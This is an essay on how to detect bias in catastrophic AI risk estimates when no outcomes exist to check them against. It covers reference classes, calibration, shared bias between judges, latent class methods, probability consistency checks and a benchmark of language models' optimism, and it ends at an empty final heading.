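# Measuring bias in risk judgments where no historical base rates exist

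## Risk judgments with no record to check them against

AI developers, outside evaluators and academic experts regularly judge how likely advanced AI is to cause catastrophes, including human extinction. No such catastrophe has happened, so they have no record to check their judgments against. Engineers who estimate how often an aircraft part fails, by contrast, can compare their estimates with later failures and learn whether they tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Without such a record, it is hard to establish whether judgments of catastrophic AI risk are biased, meaning that the errors tend in the same direction across many judgments, and researchers have had to look for indirect methods.

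Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), for example, covers four kinds of catastrophic risk from the AI company's Claude models. One is that a model automates research fast enough to upset the balance of power between nations, or does great harm in pursuing its own goals. The company rates this risk "very low". Based on this and three similar ratings, Anthropic concluded that continuing to develop and release its models passes a cost-benefit test for society.

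Without a historical record, it is hard to tell whether a risk rating of "very low" is too low. Anthropic gave that rating to harm from misaligned models (models with goals their makers did not intend). METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models from outside the companies, reviewed Anthropic's argument and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. Anthropic raised the rating to low that August, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but the new rating covered newer models, so it does not show that the earlier one was wrong. A year without a catastrophe would not settle the question either, because that is the likely outcome whether the true yearly chance is one in a thousand or one in twenty.

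Vague wording makes these judgments even harder to check. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. One reader could take "very low" to mean one in a hundred, and another could take it to mean one in a million.

Risk judgments of this sort come in three forms:

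- An expert states a probability, as when an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News in September 2026.
- A developer reaches a verdict on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it has said it will require stronger safeguards, as when Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups make novel chemical or biological weapons.
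- A developer draws a conclusion from a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting) or from a risk report, as when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, found "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from misaligned actions by the company's models.

### Base rates, and which cases to count

An insurer who wants to know how likely a driver is to crash next year looks up how often similar drivers crashed in the past. That frequency is a base rate, and the set of similar drivers is the reference class. The insurer can use the base rate as a forecast, and other people can use it to check the insurer's estimates. If the insurer gives each of 10,000 drivers a 2% chance of crashing and 500 of them crash, anyone can tell that the estimates were too optimistic without inspecting the reasoning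 behind them.

But the insurer has to choose which drivers count as similar. Suppose that 4% of drivers in Leeds crash in a year, compared with 9% of drivers under 25 and 3% of van drivers. A 23-year-old woman who drives a van in Leeds belongs to all three groups, so any of these figures could be used as her risk. The insurer can narrow the class to young van drivers in Leeds, and then narrow it again, but each step leaves fewer cases to count, and a class that matched her in every respect would contain only her.

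This is the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn described in the nineteenth century. Any event has indefinitely many properties, so it belongs to indefinitely many classes, and the rates in those classes differ. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the problem affects not only people who define probability as a frequency but also those who treat it as a degree of belief. He argued that the latter can avoid it only by placing almost no constraint on what a person may believe, and then it is unclear why the number should guide anyone's decisions.

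In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that car insurance risk estimates might vary by about 20% depending on the choice of past data, which insurers can tolerate. Estimates for AI vary far more. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff gathered candidate reference classes for the arrival of superhuman AI and calculated a rate of disaster over fifty years for each.

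| Reference class | What the rate counts | Lowest to highest | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a far more capable species | Other species that die out because of it | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Human extinction per invention (none so far) | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Products with a serious defect | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | Chance of killing everyone, extrapolated from past incidents | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
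| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance that the threat ends humanity | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest mean is more than a thousand times the lowest. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a thousand over the same period is a pessimist when judged against asteroids and supernovas but an optimist when judged against what humans did to the mammoths. Whether the estimate is too high or too low therefore depends on the reference class one picks.

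Even within a single class, the estimate depends on how inventions are counted. No invention has yet ended humanity, and an observed rate of zero is little help to a forecaster. Freitas-Groff therefore starts from a standard statistical assumption (a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior), under which *n* inventions without an extinction give the next one a chance of 0.5/(*n* + 1). The lowest rate in that row corresponds to about 81 separate inventions, and the highest to about seven broad categories of invention. The two rates differ tenfold even though they describe the same history.

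Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the exercise is rough and full of judgment calls. The starting estimate for extinction by 2070 runs from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how one combines the classes. Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which two sides trade their favourite classes and end up where they began. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that one can at least see which class would justify a high or a low estimate. For example, he
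argues that the more weight a person gives to humanity's effect on other animals, the more worried that person should be. This helps locate the disagreement, though it doesn't settle who is wrong.

### Can a probability persuade a sceptic?

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of such risks fail, at least as a basis for public policy. They draw on political philosophy for the standard that a state restricting people's freedom, for instance by limiting the release of open AI models, owes them a justification that does not rest on controversial beliefs reasonable people can reject. A forecaster must therefore be able to justify an estimate in a way that could persuade someone who starts out unconvinced. They know of only three ways to do that.

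Risk estimates usually rest on induction from past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that no reference class is ever simply correct, and that the difficulty is a matter of degree. Choosing a suitable one is easy for coin tosses, harder for car accidents, and harder still for political events such as a country leaving the eurozone, though forecasters can still compare that to past failed negotiations or treaty withdrawals. It is much harder for extinction by AI. They argue that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

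Researchers can deduce a risk from theory without past cases, as they do for large asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate what size of impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. This method depends on the system being purely physical. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and governance. The closest thing to a model estimates AI's computing needs from the presumed computing power of the human brain. It rests on much shakier assumptions and does not address the question of control.

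Without a historical record, forecasters have to rely on their own sense of the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, the median was 0.38%. In their written rationales, participants speculated about how an AI might behave and used hardly any quantitative models.

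Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions is not enough reason to trust a forecaster's judgment of an unprecedented risk. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody would believe it because of that record. They also give a mathematical objection, which compares forecaster F, who knows the true probability of every event, with forecaster G, who knows it too but never forecasts below 1%. G overstates every risk below 1%, some of them enormously. Yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F outscores G on the logarithmic score, which grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. On the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, it would take around a trillion. F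 and G differ on only one question in a hundred, and luck on the other ninety-nine outweighs the difference.

That result is correct but narrower than it seems, because F and G answer different questions in the thought experiment, and nearly all of those questions have nothing to do with rare events. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, about a thousand would be enough to tell F from G on the logarithmic score. The number rises as the events get rarer. If G's floor were one in a million and all the true probabilities lay below it, the test would need roughly ten million questions. A test with well-chosen questions could therefore detect exaggeration of moderately rare risks in principle, but in practice it could not detect exaggeration at the scale of one in a million.

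Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who find AI world-changing become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens is unlimited, so cautious forecasters have reason to give higher numbers. These are sensible grounds for suspecting pessimism, but they concern the forecasters and their incentives, and none of them measures the error in the forecasts. The essay also sets aside the reasons for suspecting optimism, arguing that high estimates carry the burden of proof because people use them to justify restrictions. Anthropic's "very low" estimate supports the decision to go ahead, so in that case the burden falls on the low estimate.

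### Deciding without an agreed number

A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replies that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI development are needless, or that they would increase the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor also maintain. The two recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and the commenter asks whether those policies should also do good if the risk is high. The reply seems right, because an argument that no estimate is reliable defeats confident low estimates as well as confident high ones.

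Companies still have to decide whether to release models, and either choice implies some view of the danger. Governments now demand that view in writing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both call on leading developers to assess catastrophic or systemic risks but largely leave the method to them. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and experts have not agreed on what they are.

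*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes separating randomness from ignorance instead of forcing all the uncertainty into a probability. In its example, you have seen three of a die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But the evidence guarantees only one star in six, so your Belief (a technical term for the strength of the evidence in favour) is 1/6. Only two sides are certainly blank, so the Plausibility of a star, which is how much the evidence has not ruled out, is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is ignorance.

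When the method is applied to AI, an expert gives three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). The ordinary probability is then C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. In one study, a sceptical group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25, which is 250 times as high. Lohn shows that both groups could hold the same Belief in catastrophe (C = 0.0005) if the sceptics were about half certain that it will not happen (N = 0.4995) and the concerned group professed almost total ignorance (I = 0.998). They would then agree on the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much anybody knows. Nobody asked the two groups how ignorant they considered themselves, so whether this is what divides them is unknown. Other evidence about their reasoning suggests that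 their Beliefs differ as well.

Anthropic's rating for novel weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", is a step towards this style of report and is more informative than "very low" alone. But the style does little to reduce bias, because an expert can be biased in stating ignorance as easily as in stating a probability. The results also depend on how the analyst treats and combines the judgments. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remainder in each case is ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If the remainder is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, their combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst applies. Lohn concedes that results can vary, and adds that policymakers should be as sceptical of these numbers as of probabilities, since both are attempts to quantify the unknowable.

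### Checking the judges

Even if a catastrophe would be unlike anything before it, judgments about its risk can be compared with past judgments made by the same people, or by the same methods, on matters that somebody could check. Experts who give a probability of extinction also predict what AI models will be able to do next year, and those predictions can be checked when the year is over. A team that decides a model cannot help anyone build a weapon can also predict how volunteers with access to the model will perform in a laboratory trial. Companies that conclude their safeguards are strong also pay people to try to break them, and those people sometimes succeed.

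Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They write that a good record at predicting AI milestones is some evidence that a forecaster will predict further ones well. They would not treat it as evidence of skill at predicting extinction, for the reason the alien example shows. An error carries over more when the checkable judgment is closer to the one that matters. A record on elections is almost no evidence about a forecaster's judgments on aliens. A biosecurity expert's record at predicting whether AI helps novices finish laboratory work is better evidence about that expert's estimate of an AI-assisted attack, because the laboratory work is one of the steps an attacker would have to complete.

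## What bias means when the true risk is unknown

Researchers must know whether an error in a checkable judgment is optimistic or pessimistic before they can apply it to a risk judgment. Optimism here means judging a harm less likely, or a safeguard stronger, than it is, and pessimism means the opposite. If the true chance of a harm is 4%, a judge who puts it at 1% is too optimistic and one who puts it at 10% is too pessimistic. Whether an error in a technology forecast is optimistic depends on how the technology affects the risk. An expert who underestimates how fast AI will improve is an optimist only where the improvement would raise the risk.

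Bias is error that leans the same way across many judgments, so a single error is not enough to show it. That error may be noise, which scatters in both directions and averages out. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) explains the difference with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the chance of two heads, which is 25%. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time is biased and answers 36% in every round. Another hears the result of an unrelated toss, mistakes it for one of the two that count, and answers 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. Those answers average 25%, so they are noisy but unbiased. A third forecaster, who sees the actual first toss, also answers 50% or 0%. Her answers contain information, but the researcher can tell this only by comparing them with the outcomes.

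Satopää and colleagues consider it "difficult, arguably impossible" to separate noise from bias when only one event is available. It becomes possible with many events. They analysed four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community had sponsored, and found that even training meant to correct forecasters' biases had worked mostly by reducing noise.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician A. P. Dawid (1982) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure. Similarly, the forecaster's 75% ranges for tomorrow's temperature should contain the actual temperature three times in four. Experienced weather forecasters come close to this. Calibration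 is a modest standard, since someone who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day also meets it. Forecasters of advanced AI mostly cannot be tested this way, because the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report.

### Five assessors and one risk

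Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone will use a new AI model to shut down a power grid within a year of the model's release. Five assessors estimate that risk, and an all-knowing observer can compare their estimates of many similar risks with the true probabilities.

| Assessor | Believes | Publishes | Record on similar risks | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0.5% | 0.5% | Nearly always too low | Bias (optimism) |
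| Baker | 0.5% | 0.5% | Too low and too high about equally often | Noise |
| Chen | 3%, surely between 2.8% and 3.2% | The same | The truth often lies outside the range, on either side | Overconfident range |
| Diaz | 2% | 2%, with advice not to release | Accurate | Caution in the decision |
| Evans | 2% | 0.5% | Accurate in private, too low in public | Misstatement for gain |

Adams, Baker and Evans all publish 0.5%, so a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell which remedy each needs. The reader should raise Adams's figures, average Baker's with other people's, and find out what Evans stands to gain from a release. Forecasting tournaments discourage forecasts like Evans's with scoring rules such as the Brier score, under which forecasters can expect to do best by stating what they believe. But these rules work only when the outcome becomes known.

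Diaz has made no error about the risk. He may work under a rule that blocks any release with a risk above 1%, because a disaster would do far more harm than a delay. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may still choose differently. But if Diaz wrote 6% instead of 2% to be safe, his published figure would be pessimistic, and a manager who added her own safety margin would count the caution twice.

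Overconfidence about probabilities is easy to confuse with bias. An overconfident person gives figures that are too extreme at both ends, perhaps 0.5% for events with a true chance of 2% and 99.5% for events with a true chance of 98%. These errors have no overall direction. But an investigator who tested this person only on rare harms would find the estimates consistently too low and conclude that the person was an optimist.

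### The bias that judges share

Errors on rare and common events are easier to compare in log odds than in percentages, because an error of one percentage point is trivial at 50% but very large at 0.1%. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at a probability of 50%, −2.2 at 10%, −4.6 at 1% and −6.9 at 0.1%. Adding 2.3 to the log odds multiplies the odds by ten anywhere on the scale.

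On this scale a simple model describes what a judge states:

*x* = θ + *b* + *e*

Here *x* is the log odds that the judge states for a risk, θ is the true log odds of that risk, *b* is the judge's bias, and *e* is noise that averages zero. A negative *b* means optimism about harms and a positive *b* means pessimism. Each risk has its own θ and each judge has their own *b*.

Now pick any number *c*, add it to every θ and subtract it from every *b*:

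(θ + *c*) + (*b* − *c*) + *e* = θ + *b* + *e* = *x*

Judges can state the same values whether the risks are low and the judges are fair, or the risks are high and the judges are all optimistic. Collecting more judgments does not help tell these cases apart. Comparing the judges on a panel can show who is more pessimistic than whom, but not whether the panel as a whole is too optimistic or too pessimistic.

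The table shows three judges' ratings of two threats, without noise. The last two rows give two possible versions of the true risks, and both fit the ratings perfectly.

| | Threat A | Threat B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge P states | −6.9 (0.1%) | −4.6 (1%) |
| Judge Q states | −6.2 (0.2%) | −3.9 (2%) |
| Judge R states | −7.6 (0.05%) | −5.3 (0.5%) |
| Truth, if P, Q and R have biases of 0, +0.7 and −0.7 | −6.9 (0.1%) | −4.6 (1%) |
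| Truth, if P, Q and R have biases of −2.3, −1.6 and −3.0 | −4.6 (1%) | −2.3 (9%) |

The panel's estimates are centred on the true risk if the upper version is right, but if the lower one is right, even Q, the most pessimistic of the three judges, understates the odds fivefold. The judges agree with one another equally well in both versions.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found the same algebra in AI models that choose the better of two answers. Many of these models favour elaborate answers, and analysts try to estimate that preference and subtract it. But the same verdicts could come from a fair judge if the elaborate answers are better, or from a biased judge if they are no better. In 48 sets of verdicts from real models, every possible strength of the preference fitted the data equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not change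 this. The resulting estimate reflected the analyst's starting assumption that elaborateness and quality are unrelated.

Statistical software that measures how severe different raters are also has to make an assumption of this sort. *Many-facet Rasch measurement*, a guide to one such program, sets out a model in which the severities of all the raters must add up to zero. An analyst who applied it to a panel of optimists would get a useful ranking from most to least severe, but the average bias would be exactly zero because the model assumes it.

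### Estimating error without knowing the answer

Doctors often have to judge a diagnostic test without knowing who is ill. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) describes a method that gives two tests to everyone in two populations, one of which has more of the disease. The six unknowns are the share of people who are ill in each population and each test's rates of false alarms and missed cases. Each population's results form a two-by-two table with three independent figures, so the two tables provide six figures and the equations can have a solution.

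The method worked well for two skin tests for tuberculosis. Hui and Walter estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases, without using data on who actually had the disease. Other researchers had given both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, and found miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%. But Hui and Walter's data would also fit if everyone who tested positive were healthy and both tests were nearly always wrong. They ruled this out because they already knew that the standard test was of some use.

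Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, tackled the same problem a year earlier for observers who sort patients into several categories. Their procedure first guesses each true answer, for example by taking the majority view, and estimates how often each observer departs from it. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to the observers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The results can identify a careless observer even when nobody learns the right answers.

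These methods get past the two-line proof by assuming that the errors are independent once the true state is fixed. If two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons, any agreement between them beyond chance must come from the disease. Hui and Walter thought this assumption reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is much less reasonable for experts on AI risk, who read the same papers and often rely on the same evaluations of the same models. When they all go wrong for the same reason, the procedure treats their agreement as the truth. Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, conclude that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

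Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, shows that under fairly general conditions these methods make judges look more accurate than they are, because they define the "truth" as whatever best explains the judges' agreement. In one data set, 666 people took three hearing tests and a definitive one. The method estimated the first test's false-alarm rate at 12.9%, but comparison with the definitive test gave 40.1%.

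Spencer also discusses 411 American burglary and car-theft trials from the 1950s, for which researchers recorded both the jury's verdict and the judge's own. Hui and Walter's method put the chance of convicting an innocent defendant at 0.9% for juries and zero for judges, though with wide margins of error. But judge and jury had heard the same witnesses. If a witness lied convincingly against an innocent defendant, both would convict, and the method would count both verdicts as correct. Similarly, experts who trust the same flawed evaluation of an AI model could all make the same error, and the method would count their judgments as correct.

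AI models used as judges show how much independence a panel can lose. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the models' errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong together on fewer than one question, but they were all wrong on 51. By a standard formula, *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The correlation here was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, while equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Dawid and Skene's procedure and a simpler weighting by accuracy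 recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

Some researchers try to model the shared causes of error directly. *CARE* (2026) includes hidden factors that affect all the AI judges, such as a preference for long or formal answers. This is more realistic than assuming that the judges err independently, but such a model still needs some assumption to separate the effect of the truth from the other influences the judges share.

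### Why judges cannot find the bias by reflection

When other people cannot see a shared bias in the judges' figures, a perfectly consistent judge cannot find it by examining himself either. Dawid proved this for a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability. Each day the forecaster gives a chance of rain for the next day, using everything he has learned so far, including how his earlier forecasts turned out. He must be certain that he will be well calibrated in the long run on any endless series of days, each picked before its weather is known. Roughly speaking, if he expected rain more often than his forecasts implied, he would already have raised them.

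Suppose that every day a coherent forecaster names a temperature that he thinks tomorrow has an even chance of exceeding, and that over many days 80% of temperatures exceed the one he named. He has to attribute this to luck, "however strong the evidence against him might be". Dawid took this as a reason to doubt the theory of coherence. He thought that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical program, and change them when they clearly fail, even though doing so is incoherent. He wondered whether a coherent forecaster could avoid the conflict by taking his own track record into account in his forecasts, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can.

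People who judge catastrophic risks get no such daily feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that without feedback a coherent judge expects to be calibrated only if he views the events as independent. An AI expert might not view them that way, because she may suspect that all her estimates depend on one theory of how AI systems learn and will be right or wrong together. She can therefore admit that she may be badly miscalibrated, but she cannot say in which direction. If she thought on balance that her 1% was too low, she would already have given a higher figure.

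Real judges are less consistent than this, and some notice their own biases. An honest judge corrects a bias after noticing it, so the bias that remains in the published figure is the part the judge has not noticed. Someone else has to find it, and can then adjust for it. For example, if the events that a forecaster rates at 30% happen 20% of the time, a reader can take 30% to mean 20%.

### When unbiased answers look optimistic

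Psychologists long believed they had found a general optimism about personal risks. They usually asked people how likely they were to suffer some misfortune compared with the average person, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). In study after study, the average answer was below zero. This seemed to prove bias, because individual risks must average out to the average risk.

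Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that people without any bias can produce this result. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate the argument with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain get. Suppose everyone knew their own future, and the 6% who will get the disease circled +3 while the other 94% circled only −1. The average would be 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76, which a psychologist would report as optimism even though every answer is correct. The scale does not go high enough for the 6% to balance the other 94%. Small samples make the problem worse because they are more likely to include too few people who will get the disease than too many.

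Good events can help distinguish optimism from this artefact. Optimists should think they are more likely than average to experience rare good events, but the artefact makes them appear to think the opposite. The few studies that varied both the rarity and the pleasantness of events found that people rated their chances below average for rare events and above average for common ones, which is the pattern the artefact produces. In five studies that controlled for the statistical problems, Harris and colleagues found no optimism, and in two of them people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

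Asking AI companies how their models compare with the industry average raises the same problem. If one careless company out of ten poses nearly all the danger, the other nine can truthfully say their models are safer than average.

Noise can create a false impression in the other direction, making a group of judges seem to overstate a rare risk. A probability cannot fall below zero, so errors about a rare event have more room above the truth than below it. Suppose a harm has a true chance of 0.1%, and half of the judges answer 1%, ten times too high, while the other half answer 0.01%, ten times too low. Their average answer is about 0.5%, five times the truth. On the log-odds scale, their errors cancel and the average is about 0.1%. Before calling a group of judges optimists or pessimists, an investigator therefore has to work out how unbiased judges would have answered the same questions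 on the same scale.

### Carrying a known error over to an unknown risk

Since neither agreement nor reflection can fix the value of *c* in the proof, the missing information has to come from cases where somebody knows θ. For catastrophic risk that means using a proxy, a checkable question or record that stands in for the outcome nobody can check. The reasoning behind any proxy goes like this:

1. On checkable questions, the judge errs in a particular direction.
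2. The process that produced those answers also produced the risk judgment.
3. So the risk judgment probably errs in the same direction.

An investigator can establish the first premise with enough questions and fair scoring. The second premise, the transfer assumption, is that an error found on a proxy also affects the risk judgment of interest. Most of the dispute about any proxy concerns this assumption. Past predictions about AI offer some evidence on how far errors carry over, but nobody can test whether they carry over to judgments about catastrophe.

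The assumption can fail in several ways. A company's staff may have nothing at stake when they predict test scores but face an approaching release date when they rate a catastrophic risk, so a misstatement like Evans's would never appear on the proxy. The two judgments may also rely on different evidence. An expert who extrapolates too cautiously from past AI progress will probably underestimate dangerous abilities too, but that habit is little evidence of bias in her judgment of whether governments would contain an attack. If she also underestimates how much AI will help defenders, that part of her error raises her estimate of the risk.

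If bias carries over only partly from checkable harms to uncheckable ones, the correction should also be partial. Suppose an expert gave a 5% chance to each of 200 checkable harms, and 35 of them happened. Her 5% meant odds of 1 to 19, but the actual odds were 35 to 165, about four times as high. On the log-odds scale, her bias is about −1.4. If the 200 harms were independent, the true factor could easily be anywhere between about 2.8 and 5.8, but chance could hardly account for the whole error.

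The same expert puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%. If her bias transfers in full, the reader should multiply her odds by four, which gives 0.4%. If none of it transfers, the figure stays at 0.1%. If a fraction *t* of the bias transfers, the reader subtracts that fraction of it from her log odds. When *t* is one half, the odds double (the square root of four is two), which gives 0.2%.

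Suppose that judges' biases average zero and vary equally widely on proxies and on catastrophic risks. Then the best value for *t* is the correlation between the two kinds of bias, reduced slightly to allow for sampling error on the proxy. If biases typically have a size of 1.4 and the correlation is 0.5, the expert's remaining bias still has a typical size of 1.4 × √(1 − 0.5²), or about 1.2. Even if her figure contains no noise, a 95% range around the corrected 0.2% runs from roughly 0.02% to 2%. The correction doubles her original estimate of 0.1%, but that estimate is still well within the range.

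A correction can also make judgments worse. When Xu and colleagues applied their adjustment to a simulated judge with no bias, its success at picking the best answers fell from 86% to 79%. They therefore recommend testing each correction on a few items with trusted answers, and keeping it only if it brings the judge's answers closer to the trusted ones. With ten or more trusted answers, this check approved no harmful correction in 6,000 decisions, although the sample was too small to rule out a failure rate of up to 6%. For catastrophic risk, an investigator can run the same check using two sets of checkable questions. For example, the investigator can measure the bias in an expert's forecasts of test scores, use it to correct her forecasts of laboratory trials, and see whether the corrected forecasts are closer to the results.

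## Consistency checks that need no outcome

Trusted answers are slow or expensive to get, but some errors can be found without them. Probabilities must obey rules, and a set of answers that breaks one contains an error whatever happens later. Suppose an expert gives a 4% chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century and, when asked separately, a 90% chance that it does not. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, but they add up to 94%. At least one answer is therefore wrong, and the errors total at least six percentage points.

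The rule does not show how to divide the six missing points between the two answers, so the right first answer could be anywhere from the expert's 4% to 10%. The check also weakens as the risk gets smaller. Putting a 1% risk at 0.1% is a tenfold error, but it changes the total by less than one point, which rounding could hide.

Two other rules work better for small risks. First, the probability of a whole must equal the sum of the probabilities of its parts if the parts do not overlap, and no part can be more likely than the whole. Second, a longer period cannot carry less risk than a shorter one inside it, so a forecaster cannot coherently give a catastrophe a 3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2040. A forecaster who gives 1% for next year and 2% for the next ten years breaks no rule, but she must believe that the danger will soon fall sharply, because a steady 1% a year would come to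 9.6% over the decade.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that allows both checks. One random group estimated the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, with an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this happens because humans cannot control advanced AI, which is only one of the ways it could happen, yet their average was 19.4% and their median 10%. This difference is larger than chance would usually produce in groups of this size, and the averages had differed in the same direction a year earlier. A third group considered only the next 100 years and averaged 14.4%, which passes the time check because it is below the first group's average.

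No respondent gave contradictory answers, since each saw only one version of the question, and Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent. The failed check has two possible explanations. Mentioning loss of control may have reminded people of a danger they had overlooked, in which case the answers to the broad question were too low. Or it may have made one vivid scenario seem more likely than it is.

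### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, applied the complement check to AI models, which people increasingly use to assess risks. They wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, small businesses, exercise routines, public policy and similar matters. For each one, a model gave the chance of the good outcome and, in a separate query, the chance that it would not happen. The score is the first figure minus what the second implies:

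score = chance of success − (100 − chance of failure)

In one of Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of failing it. A 20% chance of failing implies an 80% chance of passing, so the score is 72 − 80 = −8. Cho and Koshiyama average the scores over the scenarios and call a positive result optimism and a negative one pessimism.

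Fourteen of the 16 models tested had positive average scores, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), had negative averages. When a scenario stated the odds, such as a 25% admission rate, every model repeated them correctly and the score was zero. In smaller tests, scores kept the same sign when the instructions or the randomness of the models' answers changed. A warning about optimism lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate from 49.5% to 46.0% but did not change the sign of its score. Scores varied nearly five times as much between models as between languages.

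To find out where the scores come from, Cho and Koshiyama compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with the chat versions developers make by training them further.

| Model | Base score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
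| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 |

The further training lowered the scores of all five Qwen models and raised those of all four Llama models. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that this training sets the sign of the bias, but the Qwen chat models ended up on both sides of zero, so the table supports only a weaker claim about the direction of the change. Qwen3-14B became almost perfectly consistent, while Qwen3-4B was almost perfectly consistent before the training but not after. The Mistral comparison is weak because only 11% of the base model's answers were in a usable form. Cho and Koshiyama suggest, but have not tested, that Llama's training rewarded helpfulness and Qwen's rewarded truthfulness.

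### What the score measures

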